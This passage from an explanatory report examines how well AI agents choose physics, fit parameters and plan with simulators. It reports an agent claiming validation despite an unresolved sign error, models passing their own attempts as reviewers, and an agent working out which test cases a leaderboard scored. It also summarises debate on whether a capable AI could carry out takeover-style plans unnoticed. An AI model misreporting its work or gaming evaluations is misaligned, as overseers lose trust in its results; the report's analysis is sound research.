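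Other agents' checks were too narrow rather than circular, because they left out the cases in which the method would fail. In a cosmology task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that measures the imprint of sound waves from the early universe on the distribution of galaxies. The program always returned a precise value, even for data that didn't contain the imprint.

Even when the model noticed a problem, it didn't always fix it. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, it left a wrong sign in one of its rules and adjusted other parameters instead. It then claimed to have validated the result, although its appendix described the unresolved problem.

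The audit also found nine attempts wrongly marked as failures. In eight, the task was flawed, for example because its instructions were unclear or its tolerance was too strict. In the ninth, the reviewer agent made a mistake. Counting the nine as passes raises GPT-6 Astra's pass rate in the audit from 14.9 to 20.2 per cent. The researchers repaired the flawed tasks and repeated the affected attempts, and the published scores reflect these corrections. They could correct only the verdicts on GPT-6 Astra this way, so some of the other models' attempts may also have been wrongly marked as failures.

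About 6 per cent of the failures (nine of 143) were undeserved, compared with 94 per cent of the errors that Ansari and colleagues examined, so most of the failures on FrontierPhysics seem to be real. However, the physicists who judged them had also written the tasks, and someone who has spent months on a project may see a different approach as a lack of judgement. The researchers also had 33 of the tasks' original papers or manuscripts graded by the same criteria. These scored 96 per cent on average, but three failed a blocker.

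### Earlier tests of the same ability

*PRBench*, from March 2026, specifies more than FrontierPhysics, because the agent only has to reproduce a published paper. Its 30 papers all depend on substantial computation. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 per cent for understanding the method but 21 per cent for the accuracy of its data. Data accuracy counts for 60 per cent of the overall score, which was 34 per cent. No agent reproduced any paper in full.

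Many of the errors were coding mistakes, such as a missing factor in a formula. But papers rarely describe every numerical detail, and the agents tended to fill the gaps with whatever is most common elsewhere. Sometimes they replaced the physics with something simpler. In a task about atomic nuclei, an agent used a fixed force field when it should have calculated how the particles in the nucleus shape the forces that act on them. The nucleus had roughly the right size and total binding energy, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, and the tolerance was 0.5 million. The simplification would have been acceptable if only the size mattered.

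The forum post took these results as a sign that AI is bad at physics, which no longer holds for well-posed problems. (It also describes the papers as experimental, although their main results come from computation.) The post concluded that language models struggle with difficult tasks outside their training data, but the 49 unpublished problems count against that, at least where known methods are enough. Its narrower point, that agents fail when they have to fill in physical and numerical details that a paper leaves out, has held up better, since the audit of GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, found failures of the same kind. The post's author suspected that a better setup would have helped the agents and wanted to see newer models take the test. Without such a rerun, it is hard to say how much of the 34 per cent reflects lasting weaknesses.

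*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SimuScene, a benchmark that also seems to test how a model chooses the physics. A language model reads a description of a scene and writes a program that animates it. A second model watches the video and answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and the attempt succeeds only if every answer is yes. The best of ten models, all from 2025, succeeded in 21.5 per cent of its attempts. The second model agreed with human viewers in about 88 per cent of cases.

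But the test asks whether the animation matches the description, and the description can be bad physics. In one published example, a particle weighing 1.5 grams and carrying a charge of 1.5 microcoulombs starts at rest at the base of a dome, in an electric field of 600 newtons per coulomb. The questions require it to spiral up the wall to the top. The electric force on the particle is

$$F = qE = 1.5\times10^{-6} \times 600 = 0.0009 \text{ newtons}$$

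while its weight is about 0.015 newtons, some 16 times more. The field also pushes it against the wall and not upwards. A program that calculated the forces correctly would leave the particle at the bottom and fail the test. The 21.5 per cent is therefore weak evidence about choosing the right physics. The researchers themselves say that they were aiming for plausible motion, not numerical precision.

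In climate research, choosing the physics often means choosing between existing approximations. Clouds and patches of soil are smaller than the cells of a global grid, so climate models represent them with simplified formulas called *parameterisations*. Wu's *ESM-bench, Testing Whether AI Agents Understand Earth System Model Physics* describes a benchmark of 576 tasks based on real climate and land-surface models. In some tasks the agent must fix a bug, and in others it must choose a parameterisation or change how the code represents a process.

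In preliminary tests on one land-surface model, Noah-MP, no AI model reproduced the developers' change exactly. With a minimal prompt, the best average overlap with the developers' code was 6.7 per cent. In a later run with detailed hints about the code, Claude Opus 4.7 reached about 31 per cent. The AI models did better on bug fixes than on changes of parameterisation. These figures are hard to interpret because a correct change can look quite different from the developers' version, so Wu adds a separate review of whether a change addresses the right physical problem. But the benchmark doesn't run the altered models for long periods, so it can't detect a plausible change that slowly creates or destroys water over ten simulated years.

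### Can judgement catch up?

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from successive models on the same test. The last column below divides the overall passes by the attempts that met all the numerical checks:

| Model on FrontierPhysics | Numerical checks | Overall | Overall passes among numerically correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 60% |
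| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 27.4% | 14.3% | 52% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 59% |

Both families roughly tripled their overall pass rates within one or two releases. A growing share of the numerically correct attempts also met the physicists' other requirements (last column), which suggests that the models improved at more than getting the numbers right. Those requirements include justifying assumptions and considering realistic constraints, but also finding the right literature. With only 56 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's true pass rate on projects like these could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 37 per cent, but the improvement is too large and consistent to dismiss.

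A reason to expect slower progress is that judgement is harder to grade, which makes it harder to train. Developers can train a model on well-posed problems by rewarding correct answers, which a program can check automatically if its reference solutions are right. No such program can check whether leaving out the Moon was reasonable. FrontierPhysics accepted only 56 of 182 submitted tasks, and physicists had to read the agents' records to find out why the agents failed. Using another language model as the judge takes less work but introduces biases. In the first round of the evaluation, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 44 attempts by its own model when it acted as the reviewer, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37.

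Checking new research takes even longer. Sky News Arabia reports that ChatGPT and Claude, asked to find a topic in high-energy physics and write about it together, produced a draft within hours, which people then spent weeks checking. The report also cites Raju's view that current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth studying. That ability goes well beyond choosing the physics for someone else's question, but nobody can mark either choice right or wrong when it is made.

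Training against an imperfect judge can also teach a model incorrect physics. Wang and colleagues used their video judge to train a small model, whose score on their test rose from 0 to 11.1 per cent. On scenes like the one in the dome, however, the judge would reward a program for lifting a particle that should stay on the floor.

The argument about grading is limited, though, because poor judgement usually shows up in the numbers eventually. An agent that ignores the Moon will put the geostationary satellite in the wrong place, and a grader who knows the right place can mark the agent down without reading its reasoning. Finished research projects could therefore provide a lot of training in judgement, as long as physicists are willing to turn them into tasks. Unsolved problems are much harder to use this way. Ansari and colleagues tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics,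 and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

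## From a correct calculation to a correct prediction

The fourth premise is that if an agent chooses suitable equations and writes a program that solves them accurately, the result predicts the real system. The result may still fail to predict it for reasons that better coding can't remove: the inputs may not be known well enough, small errors may grow too fast, the calculation may take too long, or scientists may not have found the right equations yet.

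### Inputs that nobody has measured

With a thermometer, one can work backwards to the coffee's cooling constant k. The method is to guess k, simulate the cooling, compare the result with the readings and adjust the guess until the two agree as closely as possible. A program that does this usually looks for the k with the smallest value of

$$S(k) = \sum_i \left(T_i^{\text{measured}} - T_i^{\text{simulated}}(k)\right)^2$$

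Scientists call this *parameter inference*. It works well for a single unknown, but with several unknowns, different combinations can fit the same data equally well. Suppose we split k into two parts:

$$k = \frac{b}{m}$$

Here m is the mass of the coffee in grams, and b describes how easily heat escapes from the cup. A cup with 240 grams of coffee and b = 12 has a k of 0.05, and so does a cup with 120 grams and b = 6. The two produce exactly the same temperatures, so you can't tell them apart with a thermometer.

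The difference matters when the amount of coffee changes. If somebody adds another 120 grams of hot coffee before the cooling starts, and b stays the same, the first description predicts 70.2 degrees after ten minutes and the second predicts 74.5. At least one of them is wrong, although both fitted the earlier readings perfectly. A kitchen scale would be enough to distinguish between them, but more fitting to the same readings would not.

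*LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) has language models do the guessing and adjusting. In its main test, something hits a tray of bottles and glasses. A language model receives the objects' recorded paths and writes a program with its guesses for properties such as friction. The physics engine MuJoCo runs the program, and the model receives a measure of how far the simulated paths are from the recorded ones. It can revise its guesses up to 30 times. A second loop reconstructs a new arrangement of the same kinds of object from pictures, and the engine then simulates another hit to predict which objects will stay upright.

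On 100 such problems, all simulated, the best pair of language models scored 66.3 per cent, while two standard search methods that use no knowledge of physics scored about 60 per cent. But the best pair used a newer model, GPT-4.1, to interpret the pictures, whereas the standard methods used GPT-4o. When GPT-4o interpreted the pictures for both, the language model's lead shrank to about two points, which is within the spread of the results.

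The researchers also ran a small validation test, filming a robot hand as it pushed a tray of real boxes. They estimated the boxes' properties from one video and used those estimates to predict what would happen at other speeds. All the methods matched the first video about equally well, but the language models' estimates gave better predictions for the other pushes.

The estimates of a box's mass show how little the first video had settled. The real box weighed about 18 grams. The standard methods estimated 0.76 and 49.1 grams, and two language models estimated 8.7 and 12.0. A box that slides to a stop on a flat surface slows down at a rate of

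$$a = \mu g$$

where μ is the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. The mass doesn't appear, so watching a box slide reveals little about how heavy it is. Cherian and colleagues suggest that the language models came closer because they have some idea of plausible values. That helps with ordinary boxes, but it would mislead the model if somebody had filled the box with lead.

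### A good fit with the wrong planets

Astronomers face the same problem when they look for planets around other stars. A planet pulls its star back and forth, so the star's speed towards or away from the Earth changes slightly. The measured speed is

$$v(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i(t) + \gamma + \varepsilon(t)$$

where each $v_i$ is the effect of one planet, γ is the steady motion of the whole system and ε is noise. An astronomer sees only the total and has to work out how many planets there are and how each one moves.

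*Stargazer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, including Menou, 2026) gave this task to agents running on eight language models. The agents could write and run Python code, submit several answers and learn which tests an answer had failed. Two tests were statistical. The remaining differences between the fit and the data had to be at most 1.5 times the typical measurement error, and the fit had to clear the low bar of beating a flat line after a penalty for extra parameters. The other two tests were physical, and required the right number of planets and a close match between each planet's effect and the true one.

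Even on hard tasks, all eight models passed the statistical tests more than 70 per cent of the time on average. But they passed the physical tests on these tasks less than 40 per cent of the time, and no model passed all four tests on more than 6 per cent of these tasks. In one example, three planets orbited their star every 76, 112 and 167 days. GPT-5-mini found a two-planet solution that fitted the data almost to within the noise. Although the feedback indicated that the number of planets was wrong, the model kept submitting nearly the same answer until it ran out of attempts.

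The low scores partly reflect the limits on time and text, because most runs on hard tasks hit one of these limits before the agent had finished. The researchers then gave four of the models a set of instructions that Claude Opus 4.6 had distilled from its own successes on easy tasks. Two of the four improved a lot:

| Tasks solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program, no language model | 95.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
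| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with instructions | 100% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80.0% | 30.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex with instructions | 74.6% | 53.2% | 25.6% |

The conventional program did as badly on the hard tasks as the models without instructions, so the difficulty isn't specific to language models. All of these tasks used simulated planets. On 20 tasks with real observations, none of the eight models solved any in three rounds, although astronomers had published solutions for all of them. The closest attempts found the right orbital periods but overestimated how strongly the planets pull on their stars, so they would also have overestimated the planets' masses. Liu and colleagues don't report how the conventional program did on the real observations, so it's hard to say how much of this failure is due to the agents. Newer models may do better.

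### Recovering a hidden law

An agent can do far better when the data are clean and plentiful. PhysicsX, a company that sells AI for engineering, gives its own account of such a case in *How an AI Agent Cracked an Industry Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark task is to predict how a notched square of material deforms under pressure. The benchmark's creators published 500 simulations, each with the shape, the pressure and five numbers describing the material. They withheld the *constitutive law*, the formula that relates the stress in the material to its deformation.

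A researcher asked an agent whether it could work out the hidden simulator from the data. The agent's first attempt beat the best learned emulator on the benchmark. The agent then consulted stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, and tried one version of the law after another. When a fitted constant came out at 1.0535, it took this as a sign that the formula had the wrong form, because a person was unlikely to have chosen that number. It changed another constant from 1.42 to √2. The final simulator had an error of about one part in 100 million on results the agent hadn't used for fitting. The agent also reasoned about human habits to work out that the public leaderboard counted only the even-numbered test cases.

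The inference is impressive, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The data contained no measurement noise and covered the whole object, and the agent knew the five material numbers for every example. Most importantly, there was an exact formula to find, because somebody had typed one into the original simulator. Rounding 1.42 to √2 makes sense when a person chose the number, but there is no such reason to round a number measured from real steel. PhysicsX also says the work became "increasingly collaborative", so it isn't clear how much the agents would have achieved by themselves.

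### Errors that grow

Even an excellent measurement leaves some error in the starting state. In the coffee, such an error shrinks over time. In a *chaotic* system it grows, on average, by the same factor in every unit of time, until it is as large as the system allows. If the initial error is δ, the error after a time t is roughly

$$\delta\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. A prediction stops being useful when this error reaches the largest one that the user can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives the *prediction horizon*:

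$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

The logarithm makes extra precision a poor bargain. For the Lorenz system, the three equations that GPT-4 could write out from their name alone in 2023, λ is about 0.906 with the usual settings. Measuring the starting state a thousand times better extends the horizon by

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{0.906} \approx 7.6$$

time units, enough for about ten more loops of the path that the solution traces. Another 7.6 units would need another thousandfold improvement.

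Rounding imposes the same limit even when no measurements are involved. Computers normally store numbers to about 16 digits, so two correct programs that round differently will disagree completely after around 40 time units. Beyond that point, comparing their paths no longer shows whether either program contains a mistake.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies the idea to a more familiar system. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Someone who knows the position only to a tenth of a millimetre, about a million times less precisely, can still predict three or four bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, adds that better measurement can reduce some of the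 uncertainty, but quantum physics makes it impossible to remove all of it, however intelligent the predictor is.

But chaos only matters if errors grow too large within the period being predicted. The inner planets' orbits are also chaotic, but an error in them takes roughly five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so anyone sending a probe to Mars can ignore the chaos.

AI Impacts also points out that people can often still predict something about a chaotic system. Averages are the main example. Two Lorenz simulations with slightly different starting points soon give different states for the system at any given moment. But over a long run, both spend the same share of their time in each region. The average of the first variable, x, tends to zero in both, because every pattern on the positive side has an equally likely mirror image on the negative side. Similarly, a forecaster who can't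 say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July can still say that July will be warmer than January.

This doesn't work for every prediction. The averages are only right if the equations and their constants are right and stay the same. Rare events are harder to predict than averages, since even a long simulation may contain only a few of them. And an average for July isn't enough for a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who need to know the weather on one afternoon.

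### Calculations that take too long

Engineers know good equations for the flow of air and water, but solving them in full is often too expensive. The difficulty is turbulence, in which large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until friction within the fluid smooths them out. How small they get depends on the *Reynolds number*,

$$Re = \frac{UL}{\nu}$$

where U is the speed of the flow, L the size of the object and ν the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. The smallest eddies are smaller than the largest by a factor of about $Re^{3/4}$. A simulation that resolves them all needs roughly that many grid points in each of three directions, or $Re^{9/4}$ in total. It also needs shorter time steps, about $Re^{3/4}$ of them. The total work therefore grows as

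$$Re^{9/4} \times Re^{3/4} = Re^3$$

and ten times the Reynolds number costs about a thousand times as much.

A car on a motorway has a Reynolds number of around ten million. If a computer needs an hour to simulate a flow with a Reynolds number of 10,000, it would need a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, for the car. Engineers therefore calculate only the larger eddies, or only the average flow, and use simplified formulas for the rest. These formulas introduce their own errors, which a finer grid doesn't necessarily remove. An agent can help by writing faster code, but a program that runs ten times faster can only simulate a Reynolds number about twice as high in the same time.

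Agents can at least avoid wasting the computing time they have. Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SimulCost* with 11 simulators of fluids, solids, heat and plasmas. In each task, a language model had to choose a setting such as the spacing of the grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate result but takes longer to compute, and the extra time is wasted if the result was already accurate enough. The researchers measured computation by counting the simulator's arithmetic operations, so the measurement didn't depend on the computer.

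With a single guess, the five models chose an accurate enough setting in 45 to 62 per cent of cases. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, they succeeded in 66 to 81 per cent. The researchers compared the cost of these attempts with that of a plain scan, which works through about 20 preset values without any knowledge of physics:

$$E = \frac{\text{cost of the scan}}{\text{cost of the model's attempts}}$$

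A value of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the scan. Most models averaged between about 0.3 and 0.7, even counting only the tasks they solved. Cao and colleagues estimate that the models typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan. Some models jumped to a setting without testing the ones in between. Others started with a finer grid than necessary as a safety margin, then changed it only in tiny steps.

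Cao and colleagues conclude that a language model should run a scan instead of adjusting the settings by its own reasoning. A modern agent could easily write one, but the test didn't allow it to. The newest model tested was GPT-5 from August 2025, and later models may have better judgement. The comparison also favours the scan because most tasks have only one setting to tune. With 20 values for each of three settings, a full scan would take 8,000 simulations, and a model with even a rough sense of which combinations are sensible might easily beat it.

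### Where the theory runs out

For some systems, more computing time wouldn't help because nobody has equations that are good enough. The breaking of solid objects is an example. The standard theory of elastic materials says that the stress near the tip of a sharp crack is

$$\sigma \approx \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\pi r}}$$

where r is the distance from the tip and K depends on the load and on the crack's length. At the tip itself r is zero and the stress is infinite, which can't be true. The theory therefore can't say when the crack will grow, and engineers have to add a rule, usually a critical value of K from laboratory tests. This works well for many metal parts with a known crack. It is much harder to predict where a crack will start, or how it will branch, because that can depend on flaws too small for anyone to have recorded.

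Simulating wet sand, mud, foam or biological tissue raises a related problem. It requires a constitutive law, like the one PhysicsX's agents recovered, as well as the laws of motion. For many such materials, researchers use several competing formulas, each of which works for only some kinds of loading. An agent can fit any of them to the available data, but the fit doesn't guarantee that the formula will hold when somebody squeezes the material faster or heats it.

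Living systems are harder still, because a model of how a drug affects the body may contain dozens of reactions whose speeds nobody has measured in a living person, and may leave out others that nobody has discovered. Here it is difficult to separate missing theory from missing inputs. A language model trained on the whole literature can propose a reasonable set of equations, but if the literature is wrong or incomplete, the program it writes will probably be wrong or incomplete too.

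### Simulations against water and fire

Measuring the combined error requires comparing a simulation with a real experiment. *RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this for five systems. Four involved water flowing past a cylinder or a foil (a wing-like shape). The researchers added tiny glass beads to the water, lit them with a laser and calculated the speed of the flow from how the beads moved. The fifth was a swirling flame of ammonia, methane and air, whose light they recorded with a special camera. They also simulated the experiments with the same physical settings, which brought the total to 736 recordings and simulations.

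They then trained learned emulators in three ways: on the simulations, on the measurements, or on the simulations first and the measurements afterwards. They tested all of them on measurements that they had kept aside, taken under other conditions. The error was

$$\frac{\lVert \text{prediction} - \text{measurement} \rVert}{\lVert \text{measurement} \rVert}$$

so 10 per cent means that the typical error is a tenth of the typical measured value. These are the results for a U-Net, a common type of neural network:

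| System | Trained on simulations | Trained on measurements | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cylinder | 21.7% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Cylinder moved by a motor | 13.6% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Cylinder free to vibrate | 15.9% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Foil | 7.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Flame | 72.9% | 54.9% | 54.0% |

Across all the networks and systems, training on measurements instead of simulations reduced the error by 9 to 79 per cent. The flame was by far the hardest to predict, unsurprisingly, since it combines turbulence, chemistry, heat and sound.

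Some of the gap has causes other than wrong physics in the simulations. The cameras add noise, the water doesn't enter the test area perfectly evenly, some quantities in the simulations have no counterpart in the measurements, and the networks make errors too. But anyone predicting a real flow has to deal with all of these problems. The researchers used established simulation methods and no language model, so if an agent applied the same methods equally well, its simulations would contain the same errors.

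Training on the simulations first still helped most networks predict real flows somewhat more accurately, or reach the same accuracy with less training on measurements. Since measurements are expensive, even imperfect simulations can be worth training on.

### How much these limits matter for AI

Sceptics from computational physics have used such limits to argue against the popular idea that a very capable AI that knows the laws of physics can work out anything. They say that knowing a law is very different from being able to calculate with it.

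Their argument is easiest to follow for the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. Among other things, it determines the colour of an LED. The equation for the electrons fits on one line,

$$\hat{H}\psi = E\psi$$

but ψ depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. With N electrons and a grid of K points in each direction, storing it takes $K^{3N}$ numbers. For the 28 electrons of one sodium and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, a coarse grid of ten points per direction already requires $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

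Physicists use approximations instead. A fast one often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. A slower one is much better, but it was still about 8 per cent off for diamond, which has a very simple structure. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for the fast method and with the fourth power for the slower one. A fast calculation that takes 1 minute for 100 electrons would therefore take about 2 years for 10,000, and a slower one that takes 100 minutes would take about 19,000 years. These calculations also assume a perfect crystal. A real sample contains impurities, and no calculation can account for them until somebody has measured them.

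The sceptics conclude that an AI couldn't carry out an elaborate plan, such as one that relies on untested nanotechnology, by calculation alone. It would have to run experiments, which take time, can go wrong and give people a chance to notice what is happening.

Their critics reply that a problem can be hard in general and still be easy in the cases that matter. An engineer who needs a material with a certain band gap can use a rough calculation to narrow thousands of candidates to a few, then make and measure those. The engineer doesn't have to predict the gap of every possible material. An AI might also find better approximations than people have. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did so for a problem that had seemed to need impossible amounts of computing. The sceptics answer that AlphaFold isn't perfect and that success with one problem is weak evidence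 of success with the next. AlphaFold also learned from a large collection of measured proteins, and many other problems have no comparable data.

A capable system could also avoid depending on predictions that nobody can make, just as someone with an umbrella can stay dry without a weather forecast for the whole year. One commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* expects such a system to make plans that don't need such predictions. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts that chaos limits prediction, but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people.

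Control reduces the need for prediction even further. In the same forum's discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, another commenter argues that the more someone can influence an outcome, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. A good pinball player can't predict twelve bounces but can redirect the ball with the flippers. The horizon formula shows how much repeated measurement helps on its own. In the Lorenz system, an error grows about 93-fold in five time units. If someone measures the state every five units, with an error of at most 0.01, their predictions will typically stay within about 1 of the truth for as long as they keep measuring. Without new measurements, staying within 1 for 50 units would require a starting error of about $2 \times 10^{-20}$.

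This reply is strong where an agent can observe the system and act on it in time, but weaker for actions that nobody can correct afterwards, such as launching a projectile or releasing a chemical. The sceptics are also partly right, because an agent that keeps measuring and correcting is doing the experiments they said it would need. The remaining disagreement is about how many experiments a plan would take and whether anybody would notice them in time.

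## Planning actions with a simulator

An agent that can simulate the results of its actions doesn't have to try every action in the real world. Ali-Dib and Menou raised this as a safety matter in 2023, suggesting that the ability to simulate could one day influence decisions about releasing agents into the world, because highly capable agents could use it to "take more informed actions". This applies the fifth premise to agents, since better prediction lets an agent act more effectively.

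### A plan for the coffee

Suppose a robot has to serve a cup of coffee at 60 degrees. The coffee starts at 90 degrees in a 20-degree room, and an AI agent decides how long the robot waits. The agent has the cooling equation but not the value of the constant k for this cup.

It can start by proposing a few plans, such as waiting 9, 11 or 14 minutes. It then simulates each plan with several guesses for k and calculates how far the coffee would be from 60 degrees on average:

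$$\text{average miss}(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|T(a,k_j)-60\right|$$

Here a is the waiting time, M the number of guesses and T the simulated temperature at the end of the wait. With three guesses, the results are:

| Plan | k = 0.04 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.06 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 9 minutes | 68.8° | 64.6° | 60.8° | 4.8° |
| Wait 11 minutes | 65.1° | 60.4° | 56.2° | 3.1° |
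| Wait 14 minutes | 60.0° | 54.8° | 50.2° | 5.0° |

Waiting 11 minutes is the best plan because it never misses the target by much more than 5 degrees, even though other waiting times would be better for a k of 0.04 or 0.06. After five minutes of waiting, the robot measures the coffee at 72 degrees. The simulator predicts 71.9 degrees at that point for a k of 0.06, and 74.5 and 77.3 for the other two values. The agent therefore raises its estimate of k to just under 0.06 and hands over the cup after about nine and a half minutes. After the full 11 minutes, the coffee would have been at about 56 degrees.

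*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, treats comparing whole sequences of actions as a higher level of ability than predicting a single step. At the highest level, the agent also changes its model when its predictions keep failing. For example, if no value of k fitted the thermometer readings, the agent would have to change the cooling equation itself.

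The simulator only supplies the predictions. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) defines a world model as the probability of the next state s′, given the present state s and an action a:

$$P(s' \mid s, a)$$

This equation doesn't make one state better than another, so the goal of 60 degrees has to come from somewhere else. An agent with the goal of scalding the person could use the same equation and hand over the cup immediately. Without a robot, either agent could only tell somebody its prediction.

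### Plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes

Errors in a simulator are a bigger problem for planning than for forecasting. A forecaster usually simulates a course of events that somebody else has chosen, while a planner simulates many and picks the one with the best predicted result. That one may look best only because the simulator is wrong about it.

The simulated weight on a spring gained 1 per cent of energy at every step because the program used the forward Euler method. If an agent had to throw that weight as far as possible, its search would soon find that the weight flies much further after swinging for 1,000 steps, which make it about 145 times as fast. The real spring adds no energy, so waiting would gain nothing. The agent can exploit the program's error without knowing that it exists.

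Ordinary random errors are enough to cause trouble. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all equally good, with a true value of V. The simulator gives plan i the value

$$\hat{V}_i = V + \varepsilon_i$$

where the errors ε are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If somebody picks a plan without looking at the predictions, the simulator's error for that plan is zero on average. But an agent that picks the plan with the highest prediction also picks the largest error, and for 100 plans this is

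$$E\left[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{100})\right] \approx 2.5\,\sigma$$

on average. With 10 plans the expected overestimate is about 1.5σ, and with a million it is about 4.9σ. A more thorough search therefore leads to more disappointment, even though the simulator hasn't got any worse. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*.

The agent in this example gets a worse result than it predicted, but its choice does no harm because all the plans are equally good. If one plan were better than the other 99 by σ, the agent would pick it only about 8 per cent of the time. That is still eight times as often as it would by choosing at random, so even a poor simulator can be worth using.

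The problem gets worse if the simulator is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans use familiar movements and 10 use strange ones, for which the errors are five times as large. All the plans are again equally good, but a strange one will look best about 97 per cent of the time, so the search will usually choose a plan that the simulator predicts poorly.

One way to reduce the problem is to test each plan under many different assumptions, as with the guesses for k. Agility Robotics' *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap With NVIDIA Isaac Lab* describes this approach for Digit, the company's humanoid robot. The engineers look for a controller that works in many simulated worlds that are all fairly similar to the real one, rather than trying to model the real world exactly. This takes more computing but less modelling. It helps if the value for friction is wrong, but not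 if all the simulated worlds share a mistake, such as the spring's free energy.

Another is to test the winning plan in a second simulator. NVIDIA's *Train a quadruped locomotion policy and simulate cloth manipulation* recommends this to check that a robot's controller hasn't adapted to the quirks of a single physics engine. If the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for the winning plan is right on average. If the errors are equally large but have a correlation of ρ with the first's, the estimate is still too high by about 2.5ρσ, or 2σ for a correlation of 0.8. Two simulators that use the same simplified friction formula may well have errors that strongly correlated.

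The robot can also correct its movements while it is moving. Most grasping systems calculate the whole movement in advance, but NVIDIA describes a system, Grasp-MPC, that keeps adjusting as the hand approaches the object, because small errors matter most in the last few centimetres.

### Planning with a program

A planner needs many predictions. Even with two possible actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, there are more than a million sequences of 20 steps. A short program can simulate them all quickly, but a language model that predicted each state in words would have to make about two million predictions. It therefore makes sense to have the language model write a program once and let an ordinary search algorithm run it.

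According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Lehrach and colleagues built a system in 2025 that turns a game's written rules into a Python program. A method called *Monte Carlo tree search* then chooses moves by using the program to play out many possible continuations, spending most of its time on the moves that have done well so far. For the search to work, the program has to specify the legal moves, what each move changes, what the players can see, the score and when the game ends.

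An earlier paper, *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), starts from recorded examples instead of rules. According to a survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the language model keeps editing a program, and a search selects the versions that best explain what happened in the recordings. The survey adds that such methods can require a lot of computation, because the agent has to write, correct and run many versions.

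A program that fits the recordings can still make poor predictions about actions that aren't in them. *Coding World Models with LLMs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) tried the approach on a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. A small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, wrote a program with sensible variable names, and Sawtell-Rickson then tuned the constants to fit the game. The tuned program had a pole 885 units long, gravity of about minus 218 million and a negative time step, so time ran backwards. The two minus signs cancel where the program multiplies gravity by the time step. The "friction" multiplied the cart's speed by 1.6 at every step, which would make the cart keep speeding up.

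This was an informal experiment with a tiny model, and he says it wasn't very successful. Current models would probably write a correct program from memory. But his conclusion is still interesting, because an agent doesn't always need a good simulation to act well. People balance the pole after a try or two without knowing any equations, and in the short term a single rule is enough: push right if the pole leans right, otherwise push left. Similarly, the GPT-5.5 agents did slightly better on puzzle games with rules in words.

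Games also suit this method unusually well because their rules are complete. Chu and colleagues distinguish physical systems, where a formula or a simulator can often check a prediction, from scientific problems, where people know the mechanisms only partly and have to run experiments. A planner that works perfectly on a board game may have no reliable simulator to search when planning the synthesis of a new material.

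### From the simulator to the robot

Robots are the best way to test whether plans made in simulation work in reality. Having robots practise in simulation also appeals to the people who build them. In TechTarget's *How simulations and digital twins are advancing robotics*, NVIDIA's Rev Lebaredian says that collecting all the necessary data in the physical world would be "too expensive, or dangerous".

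An early example with a language model is *DrEureka* (2024), by Ma, Liang and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 an existing simulator and had it do two jobs that engineers usually do by hand. It wrote the *reward function*, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training, and chose how much to vary physical properties such as friction from one simulated world to the next. A four-legged robot trained this way could balance and walk on a yoga ball in the real world. GPT-4 set up the training, while the simulator supplied the physics and the trained controller chose the robot's individual movements.

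By late 2026, agents had taken over more of this preparation. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an NVIDIA blog post, describes how the company MicroAGI trains a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. Its agents create and calibrate the simulated environment, and the controller then trains inside it. In another company example, from NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* (2026), a product manager had GPT-6 Astra model a car's suspension and set it up in a simulator. He used the results to revise the robot's tools, including a wrench that had to reach the bolts, until the robot could remove a part of the suspension. This follows the same procedure as the coffee example, with tools being revised instead of a waiting time, but a person directed it, and the success he reported was in simulation.

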